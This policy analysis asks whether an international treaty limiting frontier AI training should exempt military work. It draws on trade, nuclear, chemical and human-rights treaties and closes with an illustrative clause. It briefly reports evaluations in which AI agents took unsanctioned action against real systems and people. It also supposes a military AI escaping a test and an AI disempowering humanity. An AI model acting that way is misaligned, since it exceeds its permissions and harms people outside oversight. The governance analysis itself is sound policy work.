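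| Proposal or statement | Main commitment | Military development |
|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | Certification of countries that enforce safety standards | Outside the plan |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | No training above 10²⁴ operations | Same limits, with lighter inspection of sensitive sites |
| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | Human control, openness and independent checks | Not mentioned |
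| Shenzhen talks, Chinese account | Coordination on risks, and human control of AI | Not mentioned |
| Shenzhen talks, American account | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | No limit |

Statements about use could still lead to limits on development. Scher and colleagues describe a possible path to their treaty that starts with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders to avoid certain uses of AI. The declaration would build on a 2024 understanding between the two countries about keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons. But the question of a military exemption would arise only in the later stages, which would restrict what the two countries may train.

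### The case for an exemption

The main reason to exempt military work is to get the leading states to join. Scher and colleagues themselves expect the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and other countries with large economies and armed forces, to sign only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests. A government that thinks a rival is close to a decisive military advantage is unlikely to give up its means of responding. If that government were American or Chinese, the agreement would lose one of the two countries that produce most frontier AI models.

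Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, modelled trade agreements between governments that cannot predict the political pressures they will face at home. They found that a temporary escape clause makes an agreement easier to reach and more durable. Similarly, a government may accept stricter limits on AI if it knows it can suspend them in a crisis.

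But Rosendorff and Milner's result depends on how much a government gives up by using the escape clause. If it gives up too little, it will use the clause constantly and the agreement will achieve little. If it has to give up too much, it may abandon the agreement when the pressure becomes too great. A government would give up almost nothing by invoking a self-judging military exemption. If the exemption covered all military work permanently, it would not be an escape clause in Rosendorff and Milner's sense, because the government would never have to return to its obligations.

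An exemption might also reduce cheating. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. Finke expects that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, unless the parties could switch off each other's chips. A government that found the agreement too restrictive might therefore train a model in secret. With an exemption, or a right to withdraw, it could train the model lawfully, and the other parties might at least know about it.

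Supporters of an exemption can add that GATT members seldom invoked Article XXI for decades. They can also cite the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their weapons while nearly all others promised not to acquire any. As Scher and colleagues note, that treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been. But it was meant to stop the spread of a weapon the leaders already had. An AI risk agreement would have to stop the leaders themselves from building something new, so exempting them would do more damage.

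### The case against

A military exemption would probably cover the most dangerous programmes. Countries at the frontier have the most capable models and strong military reasons to improve them, while countries without a frontier developer have little to exempt. The exemption would also give governments a reason to move the largest commercial projects into defence programmes, which may allow less outside testing.

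Arms control treaties have usually limited armed forces directly, and an exemption for military work would have made the three that Scher and colleagues cite pointless. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. A 1974 treaty capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. In a 1991 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to phase out more than four thousand warheads each.

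These examples show that governments will limit weapons they consider vital if their rivals accept the same limits. Verification would be harder for AI, because warships are easier to count than training runs. A military exemption would make it harder still. If a site could lawfully train above the cap, inspectors would have to establish who ordered each run and why, as well as how large it was.

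An exemption would also expose countries that had no part in the decision. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer. These governments must manage the risks of models built elsewhere, by companies they cannot license or tax. Outside the European Union, none requires developers to have their models evaluated. An AI risk agreement could give these countries some protection by setting rules where the models are built, but a military exemption would remove that protection for the models they have most reason to fear.

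Military AI work could harm other countries even if the state doing it meant no harm. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. The institute was testing the models' capabilities and did not intend to attack anyone. None of the events was close to a catastrophe, but a defence ministry training a much more capable model to break into networks would be taking a similar risk on a larger scale.

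### How much risk would an exemption let through?

The effect of an exemption depends on its size. Suppose, using invented figures, that five countries develop frontier AI. Each of the two leaders has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and each of the other three has a 0.2% chance. The agreement's limits cut each country's risk tenfold, and the risks are independent.

The total risk is one minus the product of each country's chance of avoiding a catastrophe. Without limits, that is 1 − 0.98² × 0.998³, or about 4.5% a year. If the exemption covers a quarter of the leaders' risk, that quarter stays at its old level and the limits reduce the rest. Each leader's yearly risk is then 0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 0.2%, or 0.65%.

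| Situation | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 4.5% | 37% |
| All five countries comply fully | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Both leaders are wholly exempt | 4.0% | 34% |
| A quarter of the leaders' risk is exempt | 1.4% | 13% |

A full exemption leaves the same risk as if both leaders had refused to join and the other three had complied. The leaders' signing would then reduce the risk only if it led the other three to sign, which would lower the yearly risk from 4.5% to 4.0%. The partial exemption keeps about three quarters of the benefit of full compliance.

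Whether to offer a partial exemption depends on what the leaders would do without one. Suppose they would certainly join with the quarter exemption, and would join together with probability *p* without it. With less rounded figures, the expected yearly risk without an exemption is 0.46% × *p* + 4.02% × (1 − *p*). This equals the 1.36% risk under the quarter exemption when *p* is about 0.75. Negotiators should therefore offer the exemption if they think the leaders are less than 75% likely to join without it.

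Negotiators can roughly compare two texts by multiplying the chance that the leaders join each one by the share of the leaders' risk that its limits would still cover. A text that exempts half of that risk and has an 80% chance of the leaders joining scores 0.4. A text with no exemption and a 50% chance scores 0.5, so it would be better even though the leaders are less likely to join.

The example makes exemptions look safer than they may be, because it treats the exempt share as fixed. Suppose all five countries comply at first, and then one of the two leading countries moves all its work into an exempt military programme. The yearly risk rises from 0.5% to about 2.3%. If the other leading country responds by doing the same, the risk reaches 4.0%. Racing could raise it further by making both countries less careful, an effect the example does not include.

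### Would the leaders join, and would they hold back?

People who agree about the dangers of frontier AI can still disagree about a military exemption because they predict different behavior from governments. Supporters think the leading AI countries would refuse to join without an exemption and would seldom use it if they had one. Opponents think those countries might join anyway, or would use the exemption for most of their frontier work.

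Recent evidence on participation is discouraging. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Schwab and colleagues report analyst Anton Leicht's view that international instruments cannot bind an American government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic imperative. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

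This gives only limited support to the case for a military exemption, because a government that refuses international limits on its companies will not sign just because its armed forces are exempt. An exemption would change a government's decision only if that government would accept limits on civilian AI but not on military AI, and neither leader took that position in Shenzhen.

A government's position could also change if it became more afraid of AI itself. Finke expects states to care less about preserving their sovereignty the more strongly they believe in large-scale risks from AI. Finke compares AI with nuclear weapons, where fear of war led governments to accept international inspections they might otherwise have considered too intrusive. A government that feared only its rival's models would insist on an exemption, but it might accept limits on its armed forces if it also feared losing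 control of its own models.

On the second question, the opponents have the better argument. GATT members only occasionally needed a security reason to restrict trade, and the countries they hurt could retaliate. A leader in AI would have a plausible military reason for almost every large training run. A self-judging exemption might at first cover a quarter of the leaders' risk, but its wording would not stop that share from growing.

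## What could an AI risk agreement use instead?

Arms control treaties rarely contain a security exception like Article XXI. Most let a government withdraw if it can no longer accept the limits. Some list the military activities that remain lawful, or exempt those activities from inspection. Negotiators of an AI risk agreement could borrow any of these methods, but each has weaknesses that AI would make worse.

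### The right to leave

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets a party withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and say what the events were. The negotiators took the clause from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, as Nielsen and Simpson (2004) explain, but the earlier treaty required notice but no explanation.

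The word "decides" makes the NPT's withdrawal clause self-judging, much like "which it considers" in GATT Article XXI. But a state that invokes Article XXI stays in the agreement and keeps its benefits, while a state that withdraws from the NPT has to announce it and gives up the treaty's benefits.

| Treaty or proposal | Notice | Grounds | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years, with no exit before the end of 1936 | None needed | Japan, which gave notice in 1934 |
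| NPT (1968) | Three months | Extraordinary events | North Korea in 2003, though many parties dispute it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Six months | Extraordinary events | The United States, which left in 2002 |
| START, on long-range nuclear weapons (1991) | Six months | Extraordinary events | Nobody |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Twelve months, and no exit during an armed conflict | Extraordinary events | Nobody |
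| Scher and colleagues' draft on AI (2025) | Twelve months, and surrender of AI chips | Extraordinary events | – |
| Finke's proposal on AI (2026) | Four months | Extraordinary events | – |

The United States left the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, in an orderly way. Finke recounts that President George W. Bush argued the treaty kept the country from protecting itself against missiles from terrorists or rogue states, which were outside the treaty. A party to an AI risk agreement might likewise have its best reason to leave if a country that never signed was catching up.

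North Korea's exit was much messier. It announced in 1993 that it would leave the NPT, then suspended the decision on the last day of the notice period. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea’s Withdrawal From the NPT*, it said on 10 January 2003 that it would be out the next day because it had served its notice ten years earlier. In 1993 it had cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise and the alleged bias of nuclear inspectors. Bunn and Timerbaev, two diplomats who had helped negotiate the NPT, asked how one exercise among many could have jeopardised the country's supreme interests.

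Most of the Security Council's permanent members apparently found the reasons inadequate too, according to the Acronym Institute. But the Council did nothing about the withdrawal itself, and the Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal* calls this inaction a dangerous message to other states. The parties never settled whether North Korea had left. Ford writes that officials at NPT conferences kept the country's name plate behind the chair's desk, because displaying it or throwing it away would have meant taking a position. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

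An exit clause therefore needs to specify who decides whether a withdrawal is valid and what happens to equipment the state obtained as a member. The NPT specifies neither. In 2009 the Security Council only encouraged suppliers to arrange for the return of nuclear material if a buyer withdrew.

These gaps could soon matter again. Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported on one NPT withdrawal bill in September. RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026) reported that several such bills were ready by late November and awaiting a decision by the authorities.

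### How much notice is enough?

A notice period before withdrawal gives the other parties time to prepare for the consequences or to persuade the leaving state to stay, as a commentary published by Scoop points out. The leaving state usually wants the period to be short.

Finke sets the notice period for withdrawal mainly from the leaving state's point of view. In the proposal's scenario, a country outside the agreement has acquired enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale centre is 12 months, but the fastest build of any frontier data centre so far took about four. With four months' notice, a party could withdraw in time to stay ahead. That is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements in an earlier study. Finke assumes that the parties cannot reliably predict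 or prevent the outsider's progress. If they could, a longer period would make sense.

But a party that leaves may not need to build anything. An H100, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, can do about 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 100,000 of them would complete State A's hypothetical run of 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days. If State A had that many chips when it gave notice, the other parties would have less than five months before the model was finished. With 12 months' notice, they would have nearly 13 months.

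Scher and colleagues try to solve this by making the leaving state give up its hardware. During the 12 months, it would have to move its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips out of the country, into approved hands, or permanently disable them. After leaving, it would still face sanctions or attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

The idea would protect the other parties, but a government that leaves because it fears a rival's model would probably keep the chips it wants for its own. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, and cite North Korea. They suggest that the parties could instead use switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing a licence. Either would make exit much less attractive, but a country's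 armed forces would then depend on hardware that an enemy could turn off.

Negotiators could also leave out the exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention, a state may then withdraw only if all parties agree, if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it, or in rare cases if circumstances have changed fundamentally. Finke would omit the clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, and cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. But that treaty had an exit clause, which Japan used. It is better evidence for a fixed period during which nobody may leave.

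### Is open exit safer than a silent exemption?

Suppose State A wants to exceed the training cap. If the agreement has a self-judging military exemption, State A can train its model in secret while State B remains bound by the cap. If State A must instead withdraw first, State B finds out and can respond, perhaps by leaving as well. State A therefore gains much less from withdrawing than from using an exemption, and has more reason to stay within the cap.

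The record gives this some support. Finke found that only North Korea had used the NPT's exit clause, and that no state had used the similar one in the Biological Weapons Convention. But a state may prefer cheating to leaving. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the Soviet Union joined that convention and secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. The convention had no inspectors who might have found out sooner. A right to leave makes the other parties safer only if they can also catch a state that stays and cheats.

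A state that withdraws so it can exceed one limit for a few months also abandons all the others and ends inspections, which an exemption may avoid. Russia took a middle course in 2023, when it suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Both countries said they would keep to the numerical limits, but Russia had stopped inspections, so the United States could no longer fully confirm that Russia was complying. An AI risk agreement would have to specify whether a party may suspend its duties like this, because a party could hide a complete training run just by suspending inspections.

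On balance, open exit is safer than an exemption that a government can use without telling anyone, but it is much less safe than it looks if the notice period is short or monitoring lapses before the period ends. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons adds a useful rule: a state at war when its notice expires remains bound until the war is over. Article XXI, by contrast, loosens the rules in wartime. However, no country with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty, so it does not show that powerful states would accept such a rule.

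### A list of permitted purposes

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties, bans chemical weapons "under any circumstances". It has no exception for a state that sincerely thinks it needs them. Instead, it defines a chemical weapon so that ordinary and defensive work falls outside the ban. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless a state intends it for a permitted purpose and holds only types and quantities that fit that purpose. There are four groups of permitted purposes:

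- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful uses
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that do not rely on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including riot control.

An army may therefore make a little nerve agent to test its gas masks, but it can't build a stockpile to deter an enemy that has one. A country may hold no more than one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals in total for all permitted purposes. This limit matters because a government could describe almost any stockpile as defensive research.

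An AI risk agreement could use a similar list. It might allow armed forces to run existing models, train models for narrow tasks such as translation, and defend their networks. Scher and colleagues partly do this by permitting research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or robotics, that does not advance general abilities.

State A's model would be hard to classify under the list, because the same model can repair weaknesses in the state's own networks, which is a protective purpose, and attack foreign ones, which is not. The chemical treaty's approach would be to limit the quantity whatever the stated purpose, and for AI the quantity to limit is computing power. A protective purpose could justify training up to the cap but not above it. The limit has to apply before the model exists, because a state can copy a finished model as often as it likes, which it cannot do with a tonne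 of nerve agent.

States can also interpret a list of permitted purposes broadly. In 2002 Russian forces ended a theatre siege in Moscow by pumping in an aerosol anaesthetic, which killed more than a hundred hostages. Whether this was lawful depended on what counted as "law enforcement" under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention's members did not settle the question until 2021, when a majority decided that using such aerosols does not qualify. An AI agreement could not wait nineteen years for an answer, so the body that runs it would need the power to rule on doubtful purposes within days.

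### Managed access to secret sites

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party may request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site it suspects, including a military one. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. This rule is better than the veto over inspections in Scher and colleagues' draft.

The inspected state may then use what the convention calls managed access. It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to some of the rooms, which they choose at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden doesn't break the rules.

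In State A's data centre, inspectors could count the chips and read sealed meters that record how much computing each chip has done, without seeing the data or the model. Scher and colleagues propose much of this, including entry within 24 hours and inspectors approved by both the inspected and the requesting state. But managed access is harder to apply to AI than to chemicals. A sample from a tank can show whether it holds nerve agent, even if a sheet covers everything else in the room. Inspectors can't take a similar sample from a hall of chips, so they would have to rely on the meters.

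National law can undo all this. The 1998 American act that implements the convention lets the President refuse an inspection if the President determines that it may threaten national security. In practice, this gives the United States a self-judging exception that the treaty's drafters left out, even though international law doesn't let a state use its own legislation to excuse a breach. No President had to use this power against a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, because no state requested one anywhere.

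Parties to an AI risk agreement would probably request far more inspections, since they would have more reason to suspect each other. Drafters could make each party submit its implementing law before the agreement takes effect. They could also make refusing an inspection a breach whatever the reason, so that a leader could still refuse but could not claim to be complying.

### Keeping the limit but not the inspector

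The NPT bars countries without nuclear weapons from making them, but it allows some other military uses of nuclear material, such as fuelling a submarine's reactor. That fuel would be hard for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect, because the submarine spends months at sea and its design is secret.

Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for its inspection agreements, lets a state exempt nuclear material from inspection while using it in a military project. The state must tell the agency what it plans to do and promise not to use the material for explosives. The two then agree on when inspections will stop and resume. The agency learns the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, but it has no power to approve the project and no right to classified information about it. Inspections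 resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use, and the ban on nuclear weapons applies throughout.

No country had made such an arrangement before Australia and Brazil began to negotiate theirs. Australia is acquiring nuclear-powered submarines through AUKUS, its partnership with Britain and the United States, and China has repeatedly put the matter on the agenda of the IAEA's board. The partners responded in *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, 2026). They argued that the NPT's drafters had foreseen naval reactors, and that the treaty allows transfers of nuclear material at any level of enrichment if it is not for weapons. They also denied that they intended to bypass the board, which will receive Australia's arrangement once the agency's staff have agreed to it.

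They have a good case on the text, but the arrangement will also set a precedent. A critical article from InDepthNews argues that the Australian and Brazilian terms will shape every later request, and complains that the AUKUS partners first tried to set the standard themselves. Three countries now want to use the paragraph, which lay unused for decades. The third, South Korea, told the IAEA in September that it wanted to begin talks on its own arrangement for a submarine it hopes to launch in the mid-2030s, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026).

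In an AI risk agreement, a similar clause would let a defence ministry declare a number of chips and then keep inspectors away from them, while the training cap still applied. Even a small exemption could be enough to break the cap. At half speed, 64 H100 chips would reach the 10²⁴ limit in about a year, and a military data centre with 23,400 of them would reach it in a day. Exempt chips could also start a forbidden training run without being moved, whereas reactor fuel has to be taken out of a submarine before anyone can make a bomb from it.

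An exemption from all inspection is therefore safe only for a very small stock of chips. Scher and colleagues would allow clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites, and a cluster of that size would take about four years to reach the cap on training compute. For anything larger, the agreement could excuse a ministry from visits by foreign officials but would still have to require the meters.

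### Could a state pay for the risk?

Rebalancing works in trade because lost steel sales can be valued in money, the damage stops when the tariff ends, and both countries are still there to restore the balance.

States have sometimes paid for other hazards too. In 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million. Compensation could work much the same way if a military AI agent escaped from a test and shut down another country's hospitals for a week.

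Compensation can't work for the worst outcomes. Scher and colleagues distinguish disasters that humanity could probably survive, such as a large cyberattack, from an AI system permanently disempowering people. After the second kind, nobody could pay or collect compensation. Charging for the risk in advance is not much easier. If State A's run had a 2% chance of causing $100 trillion in damage, close to a year of the world's output, the fair charge would be $2 trillion. No government would agree to pay that, and arbitrators would have no records for estimating the 2%.

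But a penalty does not have to equal the harm to deter a government. The parties could each deposit money, or a stock of chips, that they would forfeit for exceeding the cap even if nothing went wrong. A government that cares mainly about gain would comply if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of detection, exceeded its expected gain from the model. If the model was worth $50 billion to State A and inspectors had an even chance of catching it, the deposit would have to be more than $100 billion.

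That might deter a government from falsely presenting a commercial project as a military one. It would do much less to deter a government that believes its survival is at stake, which is the case security exceptions exist for. A penalty can also start to look like permission to continue, as the sanctions over hormone-treated beef did for the European Union. So a violator that is penalized should still have a duty to stop. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the council can require a violator to give up AI hardware, which suits the problem better than a payment because it removes part of the danger.

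### A narrower exception

Drafters who want to keep some exception could look to human rights treaties. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, a government may suspend certain rights in an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. It must immediately tell the other parties which provisions it has suspended and why, and must also tell them when the suspension ends. Some rules, including the bans on torture and slavery, stay in force in any emergency.

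Courts have reviewed such suspensions while leaving governments in charge of defence. After the September 2001 attacks, Britain suspended part of the European Convention on Human Rights to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that there was an emergency but ruled that the detentions went too far because they applied only to foreigners.

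An AI risk agreement could use the same structure, with the training cap in place of the ban on torture. It would also need a way to handle secrets. The commission that oversaw START met in private, with diplomats, officers and technical experts from both sides, and Wasil and colleagues report that it resolved the disputes that arose. IAEA staff have a duty of confidentiality and can face criminal penalties for leaks. Both bodies handled information that governments would not have given to an open court, though neither had to judge a security exception.

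Putting an expiry date on the exception does little about a dangerous model built during the emergency, because inspectors can't prove afterwards that the state has deleted every copy. The exception should therefore cover only duties that a state can suspend and later resume without leaving such a model behind.

The following clause combines these elements. It is the author's illustration and does not come from any treaty or proposal.

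**Temporary security measures (author's illustration)**

1. A party may suspend a duty listed in paragraph 6 for up to 30 days if it is under armed attack, or if inspectors have found that another party exceeded the training cap. It must have reasonable grounds to consider the suspension necessary for its defence.
2. Before it acts, the party shall tell all other parties which duty it is suspending, at which site and why.
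3. Within ten days, three reviewers shall decide whether the party meets the conditions in paragraph 1. The parties shall choose the reviewers in advance from countries outside the dispute, and the suspending party shall give them security clearance. They may see secret evidence at a place that party chooses, and shall publish only their conclusion. If the party withholds evidence they need, the suspension ends.
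4. The reviewers may renew a suspension once, for 30 days. When it ends, the party shall open the site, the chips and any model trained there to full inspection.
5. Nothing in this agreement allows a party to exceed the training cap, hide chips or switch off the meters that record their use. This applies in war and during any notice of withdrawal.
6. A party may suspend its duty to admit inspectors to a military site in person, and its duty to wait for approval before it trains a model below the cap.

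State A would lose under paragraph 5 because it exceeded the cap. The tribunal would not have to decide whether the rivalry with State B was an emergency, whether training counts as military supply or whether State A's officials were sincere, and a war with State C would not change the result. State B would also be more likely to find out about the run, since State A could not cite its security to justify hiding chips or switching off their meters.

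If State C attacked it, State A could still keep foreign officials out of its data centre for up to 60 days and start at once on a smaller model to protect its networks. The meters are essential because 60 days without any monitoring would be more than enough for the forbidden run. The smaller model would be fairly weak by today's standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, which is four times the cap. Better algorithms would narrow the gap, which would help State A but also make the cap a less reliable measure of danger.

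Clearing the reviewers is another weak point. State A might refuse to clear anyone State B would trust, and the two could argue over the list for years. The agreement could deny the exception to any party that has not cleared its reviewers, so that delay would hurt the state that wanted to use the exception.

The clause is most likely to fail if State A learns that State B is weeks away from a model that could disable State A's nuclear forces. State A could ask for an immediate inspection and, if inspectors confirmed that State B had exceeded the cap, suspend the lesser duties. It still could not train a matching model, and withdrawal, which requires twelve months' notice, would come too late. Supporters of a military exemption would say that no government would obey the clause in that position, and they may be right. But training a matching model would not stop State B's, and would create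 a second dangerous model. State A needs a fast way to get State B's run stopped, which the agreement's inspection and enforcement rules have to provide.
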